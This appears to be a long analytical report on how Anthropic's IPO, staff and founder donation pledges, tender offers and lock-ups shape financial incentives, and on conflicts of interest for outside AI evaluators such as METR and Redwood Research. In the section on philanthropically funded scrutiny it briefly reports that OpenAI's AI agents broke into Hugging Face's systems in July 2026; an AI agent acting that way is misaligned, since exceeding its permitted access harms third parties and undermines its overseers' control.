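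GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has found investment for a supply chain that could provide many more recipients with $15 phones. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that philanthropies are already talking to AI employees as potential donors. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, reasoned in December 2025 that his donations would do more good before the AI money arrived. An extra $100,000 adds 10% to a charity's $1m budget this year, but only 1% if the budget is $10m next year.

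Many of these groups remember FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good. When FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost promised grants and had to return some they had already received. Kaufman told Transformer that this would not happen with Anthropic's staff, because they earned their shares legitimately. A crash would reduce future gifts but would not affect completed ones.

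### Charities that own the shares

Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that the couple transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Longterm Wiki values the transferred stake at $500m. If the stake was worth that much at the March 2025 share price, and the nonprofit has sold none of it, it was worth about $7.4bn at the listing.

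The couple can no longer get richer from the shares they transferred, but they may still care what the money could do for their causes. If the nonprofit still holds the whole stake, a delay that lowered Anthropic's price by 5.5% would cost those causes about $400m. Transformer's figures imply that Moskovitz's own fortune was around $10bn in March 2026. On these rough numbers, Anthropic shares could make up two fifths of what the couple have left to give.

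In a hostile post on X, Bass (2026) identified the nonprofit as Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and valued the stake at more than $7.7bn. He argued that METR, the group that tests AI models for danger, relies on funders who would be ruined if Anthropic failed, and is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". The couple have not confirmed where the shares are, and METR takes no money from AI companies. Bass also exaggerates when he says the funders would be ruined, because they have a Facebook fortune too. His milder point is still reasonable, because the biggest funder of AI safety work may well have more to spend when Anthropic does well.

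Moskovitz's behaviour is evidence against the idea that such a stake keeps its holder quiet. In a statement published on the day of the listing, he said that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier "should slow down and stop racing". Following his advice could cost his causes hundreds of millions of dollars. He is free to be blunt, however, because he was a billionaire before Anthropic existed and doesn't need a grant from anyone who works there.

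A charity that sells its shares quickly and spreads the proceeds across other investments no longer depends on Anthropic's share price. It would need to choose those investments carefully, since an ordinary US share fund holds many technology companies. It may also regret selling early. FTX had put $500m into Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reports that the sale of its stake in 2024 raised $884m for FTX's customers. Anthropic's share price rose nearly fifteenfold between March 2025 and the listing, so the same shares would have been worth at least $13bn. Trustees who know this may be tempted to keep their shares.

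A nonprofit that hopes for money from Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund cannot diversify the fund's holdings, and it depends on the company's goodwill as well as its share price.

### Charities that hope for gifts

Donors can change a field even if no charity alters its views to please them. Anthropic's staff will give to groups whose approach they find sensible, and those groups will hire more people and publish more research. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that donors from AI companies would tend to favour charities that suit their interests and opinions. It also warned that charities may avoid anything that could put off future donors.

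Transformer expects money to flow to groups that evaluate models, research alignment or write practical proposals for governance, but expects little for groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal doesn't establish that motive, because a grantmaker could also doubt that her campaign works. An outsider would have trouble telling which reason was behind the refusal, and the grantmaker might too.

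Anthropic has recognized part of this problem. The February 2026 version of its safety policy recommends that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares would meet the requirement as usually understood, but it could still be hoping that Anthropic's staff will fund its next five years of work.

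Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Asked separately how large it might become, he said he had little idea, because Anthropic's donors are a group of individuals. Having many donors protects a charity if the donors decide independently. Suppose an evaluator has 20 equal donors at Anthropic, and each has a 10% chance of stopping after a harsh report on the company. If they decide separately, the chance that more than half stop is less than one in a million. If they all follow the same adviser or the same office opinion, there is a 10% chance that the evaluator loses all 20.

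*Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, raised the concern that staff donors' opinions may be correlated and will probably be pro-Anthropic. Their wealth is certainly correlated while they hold the same shares. Coefficient has publicly asked for more AI safety funders to correct its own blind spots, but employees who give through Coefficient will do little to correct them.

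A charity can also refuse the money. The rules below come from Transformer's March 2026 reporting, the organizations' own pages and, for the AI Now Institute, Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute*.

| Organization | What it does | Money from AI companies | Money from their employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models for danger | Refuses cash, accepts free use of models | Refuses |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts | No rule reported |
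| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | Research and advocacy on AI risk | No rule reported | No published rule |
| Tarbell Center | Funds journalism about AI and publishes Transformer | Refuses it from leading developers | Refuses it from leading developers' staff |
| AI Now Institute | Researches and criticizes the AI industry | Refuses | No rule reported |

METR's rule has become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees as long as they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR now says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept gifts made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The ban removes METR's most obvious reason to please Anthropic's staff, but it also closes off a large potential source of income while AI companies are bidding up researchers' pay.

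The wording seems not to cover money that passes through a grantmaker. An Anthropic employee could give to a pooled fund, whose managers could then choose to support METR without any direction from the employee. METR already receives money indirectly from Coefficient. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) traces $10m of METR's recent funding to a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND tacitly intended the money for METR, but admits there is no proof. An employee who gave through a fund could hardly punish METR for a critical report, but METR's income could still fall with Anthropic's share price.

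FAR.AI publishes rules on a different kind of conflict, which arises from its contracts with AI companies. *We are committed to transparency* explains that FAR.AI discloses its funding in its papers, but that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models. FAR.AI promises never to sign away its right to discuss models that are already public. The public can therefore expect to hear its opinion of a released model, but perhaps not what it found before the release, when a warning could still have delayed the model.

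Politicians who regulate AI receive money from Anthropic and its employees too. By March 2026 the company had given $20m to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, and employees had given about $401,000 to the campaigns of four such candidates. These donations support more regulation of the donors' own industry, which is evidence that Anthropic money does not always buy leniency. But politicians who rely on the money may still prefer the rules that are least burdensome to Anthropic.

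### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient, according to Gyges. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

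These connections matter more now that Anthropic has given outside evaluators a formal role. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed the company to giving evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison. METR has only about 35 employees, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

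The comparison with accountants is fair, and it still applies to evaluators who refuse donations. In the auditing experiment described earlier, people favoured a client even though accurate private valuations earned them money. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff every day could come to see the evidence as they do without taking any money from them. On the other hand, former insiders know where to look. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR because he wanted to hold AI companies to account, and his friendships at Anthropic did not stop him from criticizing it in public.

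Rules can deal with the closest relationships. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. METR promises to reduce its conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports, but disclosure helps readers less than giving the work to someone without the conflict. With 35 people, METR might struggle to find an expert on a particular danger who has no friends at Anthropic. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would at least show how many of its staff could pass an auditor's test for conflicts of interest.

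### Work that nobody else pays for

Berger argues that without philanthropy much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies would not exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood had received $36.6m from Coefficient in November 2025, and Berger says Redwood's work clearly depends on philanthropic support. Governments have set up their own AI safety institutes but have struggled to keep staff.

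That is a strong reason to accept the money, especially if companies would otherwise investigate themselves. But it doesn't make the recipients independent. If Anthropic's staff became Redwood's main donors, readers could reasonably wonder whether Redwood was too gentle with Anthropic, or too harsh with OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor.

TNW adds that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just as the need for checks grew. Whether the need grew would depend on why the shares fell. Checks might become less urgent if customers wanted less AI, but an accident that frightened investors would give evaluators more to do while their donors had less to give. A multi-year grant paid in cash up front would fund an evaluator through such a period, and the donor couldn't take it back after an unwelcome report.

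## How much of the incentive does a pledge remove?

An employee who pledges half of their shares to charity halves their interest in Anthropic's share price only if they don't care what happens to the pledged half. People who give money away usually do care, and when the price falls, they lose some of their own wealth and their charities receive less. If Anthropic matches the gift, the charities' loss can be much larger than the donor's.

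### A model of a pledged grant

The model below is original and deliberately simple, and comes from neither Anthropic nor its critics. An employee has a grant worth *V* and pledges a fraction *p* of it. Anthropic adds *m* shares for each share given. The employee values a dollar received by charity as much as *w* dollars of their own, so *w* is 0 for someone indifferent to the charity and 1 for someone who would just as soon the charity had the dollar. Their stake in the share price is then

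*V*[(1 − *p*) + *w*·*p*·(1 + *m*)]

The first part, 1 − *p*, is what the employee keeps. The rest is what charities get, including the match, scaled down by how much the employee cares about it. If the share price drops by 10%, the employee feels a loss equal to 10% of the whole stake.

Without a pledge, the stake is *V*. Each dollar pledged removes a dollar from the part the employee keeps and adds *w*(1 + *m*) through the charities. Pledging therefore lowers the stake only if *w* is less than 1/(1 + *m*). That threshold is one quarter under Anthropic's old three-for-one match and one half under the current one-for-one match. The threshold is one for the founders, because Anthropic doesn't match their gifts.

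Suppose an early hire has $10m in shares, pledges half on the old terms, and values a charity's dollar at 50 cents. They keep $5m, and charities stand to receive $20m, which the employee values as much as $10m of their own. The pledge raises their stake from $10m to $15m. The table gives the stake for other values of *w*, per $10m of shares.

| Value the donor puts on a charity's dollar | Early hire, half pledged, matched three for one | Later hire, a quarter pledged, matched one for one | Founder, 80% pledged, no match |
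|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.0m | $7.5m | $2.0m |
| 10 cents | $7.0m | $8.0m | $2.8m |
| 25 cents | $10.0m | $8.75m | $4.0m |
| 50 cents | $15.0m | $10.0m | $6.0m |
| $1 | $25.0m | $12.5m | $10.0m |

The match makes giving more attractive and brings charities more money, but it also means that a pledge reduces the donor's interest in the share price by less. Anthropic doesn't match the founders' pledge, so it lowers their stake for any *w* below 1, and because the pledge is so large, it lowers their stake more than a smaller one would.

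An employee who cared only about their own wealth and the charities' would pledge when *w*(1 + *m*) is greater than 1, which is also when pledging raises their stake in the share price. In this simple version, a pledge reduces that stake only for people who had another reason to make it, such as a sense of duty, pressure from colleagues or a wish to protect their own judgement. An early employee with cheap options would keep about 64 cents of each dollar after federal and Californian tax. If we ignore the tax deduction, this lowers the thresholds to about 0.16 on the old terms and 0.32 on the new.

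The pledges are too small to much change the staff's overall incentive. By TechCrunch's count of pledged shares, they would have reduced the staff's combined stake by less than 9% even if none of the donors cared about the charities.

The charities' part of the stake has already fallen a good deal in value. TechCrunch estimated the giving connected with Anthropic at $156bn. Canelakes recalculated that estimate at the closing price on 23 November, two trading days after the listing, and got $144bn. About half of the $12bn fall was in the value of employees' pledges and the company's match, and the rest was in the company's own fund.

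Treating concern for charity as a source of bias may seem perverse, because someone who cares enough about strangers to give them millions presumably also cares whether an AI model harms them. The six-month delay in the earlier example lowered the share price by 5.5% and the chance of disaster by two percentage points. For the early hire with the $15m stake, the delay costs the equivalent of $825,000. But if they also value each dollar of harm to other people at 50 cents, they will favour the delay as long as the disaster would do more than about $80m of damage. Any disaster that the safety staff worry about would do far more damage than that.

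A generous employee is thus a better judge than a selfish one when the danger is plain. This is less clear when a test result is ambiguous, because people know to distrust a conclusion that makes them rich but may be less suspicious if the money will buy malaria nets.

### Why selling does more than pledging

So far every personal dollar has counted equally in the model, but losing $1m matters more to someone who has $2m than to someone who has $20m. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. Losing 10% of their wealth then reduces a person's satisfaction by the same amount whether they are rich or poor.

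Suppose an employee has $10m in Anthropic shares and $2m in other savings, and the share price halves. For simplicity, suppose also that they don't care about the charity. Their loss of utility is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their wealth before the fall to their wealth after it.

| | Wealth before the fall | Wealth after the fall | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the shares | $12m | $7m | 0.54 |
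| Pledges half | $7m | $4.5m | 0.44 |
| Sells half, before tax | $12m | $9.5m | 0.23 |

Pledging and selling both leave the employee with $5m in shares, and the fall costs them $2.5m either way. But the seller also has $7m in cash and savings, while the donor has $2m, so shares make up 42% of the seller's wealth and 71% of the donor's. The seller can therefore worry less about the price. Tax narrows the gap only a little. If the seller kept 64 cents of each dollar sold, their loss would be 0.28.

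Pledging appears to remove even less of the incentive when the employee also values the charities' money. Let *w* now be the value to the employee of a charity's dollar relative to a personal dollar at their starting wealth of $12m. If the share price halves, an early hire who pledges half on the old terms loses 0.44 through their own wealth and 0.83*w* through the charities. This total exceeds the 0.54 they would lose with no pledge once *w* is above about 0.12. For a later hire who pledges a quarter, the threshold is about 0.18.

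A pledge removes even less of a founder's incentive. Suppose a founder has $20bn in Anthropic shares, $280m in cash from the offering and nothing else. If the share price halves, the natural log of their wealth falls by 0.68 without a pledge and by 0.63 if they have given away 80% of their shares. The difference is small because Anthropic shares still make up more than nine tenths of what they have left.

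I would not lean hard on that last figure, a cautious economist might say, and rightly.

Under logarithmic utility, going from $2bn to $4bn matters as much as going from $2m to $4m, but few people could name anything they would buy with the second $2bn. If more money no longer matters to the founders personally, neither the share price nor the pledge has much effect on their private interests. They would still care about their causes, their standing and the company.

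A pledge to give away everything above a fixed amount would remove more of the incentive. If a founder's stake fell from $20bn to $10bn, they would personally lose nothing if they had pledged everything above $1bn, but $2bn under the 80% pledge.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that the value of the gift keeps rising and falling with the share price. This stops once the charity or donor-advised fund sells the shares. After that, the early hire who gave half of a $10m grant has a stake of $5m, however much they care about the charity.

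The problem is therefore the months before the transfer. The lock-up keeps most of Anthropic's staff at that stage for now. The founders have set no dates and could leave their causes dependent on the share price for decades.

A real employee's *w* also varies over time. They may care intensely about a charity in the week they visit it and hardly at all during a product launch. Some who pledged in 2022 or 2023, when the shares were cheap, may never have thought of the pledged half as theirs, so they may feel no loss when its price drops.

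A larger doubt is whether bias shrinks in proportion to the stake. In the auditing experiment described earlier, participants favoured their client even though they were paid to be accurate. If being on a side is enough to bias someone, an employee who has given away half of their shares might be nearly as biased as before. No experiment has tested this on people with fortunes this large.

### How firm the promises are

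A pledge requires trust until the shares reach a donor-advised fund, when the gift becomes final. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many shares employees have given this way, but the company's accounts allow a rough estimate. The six-month charge that Weinberg reported corresponds to between 25 million and 47 million matching shares. If Anthropic records the charge when employees complete their gifts, and adds an average of 2.3 shares for each share they give, employees gave between 11 million and 20 million shares in that half-year, or 5% to 9% of what they have pledged.

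The next best option is a written contract. The London charity Founders Pledge, which is unrelated to the similar-sounding promise by Anthropic's founders, asks entrepreneurs to sign one. According to CharityJob's *About Founders Pledge*, every member makes a legally binding promise to donate a percentage of their personal proceeds when they sell their shares. Members have pledged more than $3bn since 2015. People who have already sold their shares can join by committing part of their current wealth instead.

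Such a contract makes it harder to back out after becoming rich, when the temptation is greatest. But it takes effect only when the member sells shares. A member who holds their shares for twenty years owes nothing during that time, and both the member and the charity gain from a higher share price until the sale. To enforce the contract, the charity would also have to be willing to sue a donor.

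The promise by Anthropic's founders is weaker, since they can legally withdraw it. How much it reduces their incentive today depends on what they expect to do. A founder who is certain of giving away 80% already thinks of only a fifth of the shares as their own, even if they later change their mind. One who sees a 50% chance of following through expects to keep 60% on average. Outsiders can't see what the founders expect, so they have to judge from what other rich people have done after making similar promises.

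### The record of the Giving Pledge

The best-known of those promises is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or at death. Jacobin's *What the Giving Pledge Really Gave Us* (2025) calls it "a promise, not a contract", and concludes that whether it has bound anyone depends on how you measure compliance.

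*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, measures each signer's giving as a share of their gifts plus their remaining wealth. John Arnold, a former energy trader, and his wife, Laura, had given about $4.76bn and had $2.93bn left, so their share was 62%. They were the only living couple among the original American signers to pass 50%. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had given an average of 17.8%.

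Their wealth had meanwhile grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), Collins said that fortunes were growing faster than their owners gave them away, and added, "That's not the fault of the billionaires."

The scoring penalizes people who give early. A signer who had $2bn in 2010, gave away $1bn at once and saw the other $1bn grow by 283% would now have $3.83bn. Collins and colleagues would score them at 21%, although they gave half of everything they had. The living signers also haven't broken the pledge, because it lets them wait until they die.

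The signers who have died are a fairer test. Only eight of the 22 had given at least half. One of the eight, Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8bn before he died. The average given was 43%, much closer to the promised half than the count of eight suggests, and some estates are still unsettled. Some of the review's figures are inconsistent. It counts 13 people below half, which leaves one of the 22 unaccounted for, and it values the fortunes of the 14 original signers who died at more than those of all 22.

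Missing data could also make the signers look less generous than they are. Collins and colleagues relied on foundations' tax filings, press reports and the donors' own announcements. They could not count most gifts to donor-advised funds or payments through private companies, since neither has to be made public.

In another respect the scoring is lenient, because the review counts money as given once it reaches a signer's own private foundation, even if the foundation hasn't spent it. About 80% of the $206bn that the original signers had given went to such foundations. An Anthropic founder could likewise meet the 80% pledge by moving shares to a family foundation that held on to them. The founder would be poorer on paper, but the foundation's plans would still depend on the share price.

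eJewishPhilanthropy's *SURVEY SAYS* describes the Institute for Policy Studies as generally critical of policies that allow people to become so rich. The Giving Pledge's spokeswoman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the pledge had created new norms of generosity and mobilized billions of dollars. The institute and the spokeswoman could both be right. The figures don't show whether signing made anyone more generous, because they don't compare signers with similar billionaires who didn't sign.

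Some of the most generous people never signed the Giving Pledge. Fortune (2026) cites Forbes estimates that George Soros, who hasn't signed, has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett, who helped start the pledge. Buffett has given more in dollars. Neither Soros nor John and Laura Arnold would meet the 80% that Anthropic's founders have promised.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press in a story carried by AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to move faster, because they believe the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise. That belief could also slow their giving, because someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years may be too busy building it to give anything away.

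### What Anthropic's founders have given so far

There is public evidence of one transfer by a founder. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the share filing that 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under Dario Amodei's name belong to donor-advised funds. He still votes these shares but no longer owns them. They were worth about $380m at the listing price, or about 2% of what he has promised.

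The other six founders may have given shares too. The filing's ownership table wouldn't show shares that a founder gave away along with their votes. But if the six started with equal stakes, they can't have given very different amounts, because their holdings are still close. Sam McCandlish has the smallest holding, 12.4 million shares fewer than Tom Brown, who has the largest. Gifts, earlier sales or a smaller initial stake could explain that gap.

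Reading much into the low total would be unfair, because private shares were difficult to give away and the founders' lock-up now lasts up to a year. Amodei's gift shows that some transfers were possible before the listing, though perhaps not on the scale of the pledge.

The founders' interest in giving began long before they were rich. Jared Kaplan recalled in 2025 that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, once shared a car and spent the journey discussing which charities could do the most good. According to AsiaOne, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the day after the listing that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children.

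Progress will be easier to check from now on. The founders promised a percentage of their equity, so anyone can measure their progress by counting shares, and a rising share price won't distort the result as it does for the Giving Pledge. US securities rules require directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of shares within two business days. The rules will cover at least Dario and Daniela Amodei. If neither has reported a substantial gift a year or two after the lock-up ends, critics will have a much stronger case than they do now.

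### Whether a good deed excuses a later lapse

A pledge could even worsen the donor's judgement through moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to behave less well afterwards.

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. Good deeds may earn a person moral credit, which they can use to offset a later act they know is wrong. Or good deeds may serve as credentials, which change how the later act is interpreted. The second seems more relevant to Anthropic. If a founder who is giving away 80% of their shares decides to release a doubtful model, both the founder and observers can more easily believe that money didn't influence the decision.

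In the classic experiment on credentials, from 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller asked participants to choose the best of five job applicants. The outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black man for some participants and a white man for others. Participants then said whether a second job would suit one sex or one race better. Those who had been given the chance to pick a woman or a Black man were more willing to say that the second job suited men or white people better.

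Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 932 Americans and found no consistent effect. The difference was close to zero when the question was about race, and went the opposite way, by between 0.38 and 0.50 standard deviations, when the question was about sex. Other attempts to repeat well-known licensing results have failed too. In one, people who had bought environmentally friendly products were no more likely to cheat afterwards.

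In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), Rotella, Jung and colleagues offer an explanation for the failed replications. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted them by whether anyone could see what the participants did. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found an effect of about half a standard deviation when others were watching and none when nobody was. They infer that people behave worse after a good deed because it has improved their reputation enough that they can risk some damage to it. Many of the failed replications took place online, where nobody was watching the participants.

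That explanation is plausible but not proved. The experiments with observers differed from the others in many ways, and for 35 of the studies, Rotella and colleagues could not tell whether participants were observed. They also expected licensing to be stronger when the later act was morally ambiguous, but it wasn't. This weakens the case for applying the idea to AI testing, where nearly every hard decision is ambiguous.

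If licensing depends on reputation, the founders are more exposed to it than their staff, because their pledge is famous while most employees' pledges are private. Many of those employees also made their pledges years ago, and Rotella and colleagues left out experiments in which people recalled a good deed from the distant past, because the theory predicts no licensing in those cases. Even for the founders, the evidence comes from small lapses, such as giving less to charity or cheating for a few dollars, soon after small good deeds. It tells us little about whether a pledge would lead someone to misjudge a dangerous model.

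The pledge's effect on other people may be the more serious risk. Rotella and colleagues cite research showing that observers judge people with good reputations less harshly. A director, regulator or journalist who takes the 80% pledge as proof of good faith may ask fewer questions about the next release, while the founders still own nearly all the shares they have promised to give away.

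## Does being able to sell loosen the tie to the share price?

An employee who sells shares no longer gains or loses when the price of those shares moves, regardless of their values or later decisions. They also keep the cash, so selling half of a holding removes more of the incentive than pledging half. But for most of Anthropic's history, staff could sell only when the company arranged it, and since the listing, a lock-up has prevented them from selling most of their shares.

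### How a tender offer works

Anthropic's staff need the board's approval to sell their shares. Anthropic (2026) warned in February that any transfer without this approval is void, so the company would not recognize the buyer as a shareholder. The warning lists eight trading platforms. Two of them, Forge and Hiive, replied that they only handle transfers the issuer has approved. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) notes that most start-ups have similar rules.

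A tender offer is the approved way for staff to sell their shares. The company finds investors to buy the shares or buys them itself. It sets the price, often the one from its latest funding round, and decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. US securities rules give staff at least 20 business days to say how many shares they want to sell. If they offer more than the buyers want, the company usually cuts everyone's sale in proportion.

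Employees can sell only vested equity, and the tax depends on its form. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide from a wealth manager seeking Anthropic's staff as clients, warns that grants which look alike can have very different tax consequences. Someone who exercises options and sells the shares the same day pays tax on the gain as if it were salary, and keeps a little under half of it at the top federal and Californian rates. Someone who exercised more than a year before selling usually pays the lower rates on long-term gains and keeps about 63%.

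### The sale of early 2026

Mascarenhas and Ghaffary's *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 bil valuation* reported for Bloomberg on 4 February that Anthropic was preparing to let some of its staff sell shares. The sale, to outside investors, had begun by 23 February. TechBriefly's *Anthropic initiates 6 billion share sale at 350 billion valuation* (2026), which relays a second Bloomberg report, put the likely total at $5bn to $6bn, depending on how many people took part. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, current and former staff could sell if they had worked at Anthropic for at least a year.

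The $350bn was the company's value before it raised $30bn in its February funding round, which brought its value to $380bn, so staff were apparently offered the same price that the new investors had paid. That was about $25.91 a share, adjusted for the later split.

The sale closed around the start of April, and staff had offered fewer shares than the buyers wanted. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares* that some investors received all the shares they asked for, while others could spend only part of the money they had set aside. The final total and the number of sellers are not public.

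Even a full $6bn would have turned little of the staff's equity into cash. At the tender price, the 2.8 billion options and restricted units that staff held at the listing would have been worth about $73bn, so $6bn is roughly 8% of them. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic granted some of those after February and because staff also owned shares outright.)

Anthropic had run a smaller sale the year before. The Information reported in 2025 that the company itself would buy shares from people who had worked there for at least two years, at its March 2025 valuation of $61.5bn. OpenAI held a much larger sale in October 2025, when outside investors bought $6.6bn of shares, according to CNBC.

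| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $61.5bn | $500bn | $350bn |
| Buyer | Anthropic | Outside investors | Outside investors |
| Who could sell | Staff with two years' service | People who had held shares for two years | Staff with one year's service |
| Limit per person | 20% of holdings, up to $2m | $30m | Not reported |
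| Amount sold | Not reported | $6.6bn, of up to $10.3bn allowed | Less than $6bn |

Anyone who sold the full $2m in Anthropic's first sale gave up shares that were worth about $30m by the listing. The shares had already risen more than fourfold by early 2026, and colleagues presumably knew that the sellers had missed that gain.

### Why staff kept their shares

Drecksler attributes the shortfall to optimism about the company. Staff had grounds for it, because the price dated from February and the business had grown a great deal since, with annualized revenue rising from $19bn in March to more than $30bn in April. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*, adds that within about two weeks of the close investors were reportedly offering to buy in at a valuation of $800bn, and that by early May the price on Forge implied $1tn. Smalera writes for a firm that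 trades private shares and has an interest in showing that official prices are too low, but the funding round at $965bn later that month supports his claim.

The expected listing also removed the usual reason to accept a tender offer, which is that nobody knows when the next one will come. An employee who thought Anthropic would list within the year could wait and sell at the market price.

Tax probably mattered less. Someone who had exercised options a few months earlier could save about 15 cents on each dollar of gain by waiting until they had held the shares for a year. But most of the tax is owed no matter when a person sells, and anyone with unexercised options gained nothing by waiting without exercising them.

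Some employees were keeping shares to give away. Under the old three-for-one match, if an early hire sold a share meant for charity, the charity would have lost four shares. By TechCrunch's count, employees had pledged about 240 million shares by the listing. At the tender price, those shares come to $6.2bn, about as much as the buyers wanted in total. But staff also had roughly ten times as much unpledged equity. Much of it had not vested, but the pledges can still hardly explain the whole shortfall. A limit on how much each person could sell, if there was one, might also explain some of the shortfall.

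OpenAI's staff also sold much less than they were allowed to in their company's share sale, although OpenAI did not match donations and had no listing a few months away. CNBC's source called this a sign of confidence in OpenAI. The reasons Anthropic's staff held back may therefore not have been specific to Anthropic or its mission.

The shortfall is therefore poor evidence about anyone's character. A person who cared only about money and expected the price to triple would have kept their shares. Someone who believed in the mission and trusted the company to succeed would have kept them too, as would someone who wanted to give more to charity later. Among the sellers, one might have been buying a house and another trying to keep the share price from influencing their judgement. Even a full list of who sold how much would not reveal these motives.

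The decision's effect on their incentives is much clearer. An employee who declined to sell $1m of shares in the spring had $3.2m tied to the share price by the listing.

### What the lock-up allows

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering and considering longer lock-ups than usual. In the end, only the founders sold in the offering. Staff could sell a tenth of their locked-up shares on the market from the first trade.

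The dates below come from accounts of the final prospectus in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

| When | Who can sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than founders | 10% of their shares, up to 315 million in all |
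| Four dates from 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Mainly larger holders | About 1.3 billion shares in all |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | Staff, among others | Another 35% of staff shares; 1.7 billion shares in all |
| By mid-May 2027 | Most remaining holders | The rest |
| About 180 days after the listing | Founders | 29% of their shares |
| By mid-November 2027 | Founders | The rest |

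At the listing price, the 315 million shares were worth about $26bn, more than four times what investors had wanted to buy in the spring. Outsiders can't tell how many of those shares staff sold, because ordinary employees don't have to report their trades. MarketWatch reports that 857 million shares changed hands on the first day, but most of those trades could have been between investors.

An employee with $10m in vested shares at the listing price could sell $1m of them on the first day and another $3.5m after the annual results, probably in February or March. The other $5.5m might have to wait until May. Even an employee who wanted to sell everything would therefore keep nine tenths of the shares through the winter.

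Employees can lose money by waiting to sell. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which cost employees who had kept theirs.

The lock-up also covers gifts. Otherwise, an employee could give shares to a donor-advised fund that sold them the next morning. Lock-up agreements normally prohibit hedging too, meaning bets that pay out when the share price falls.

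Some staff will still face limits on when they can sell after the lock-up ends. *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's template for that section of a prospectus, makes later sales subject to the company's insider trading policy and securities law. Listed companies usually let staff trade only in certain weeks after each set of results, and it is illegal at any time to trade on important information that the public does not have. These rules particularly affect safety staff. A tester who has just found that the next model is dangerous may know something that would lower the share price, and so cannot sell until the finding is public or no longer matters. Staff with the most reason to avoid a financial stake in a safety decision may therefore have to keep their shares while they make it.

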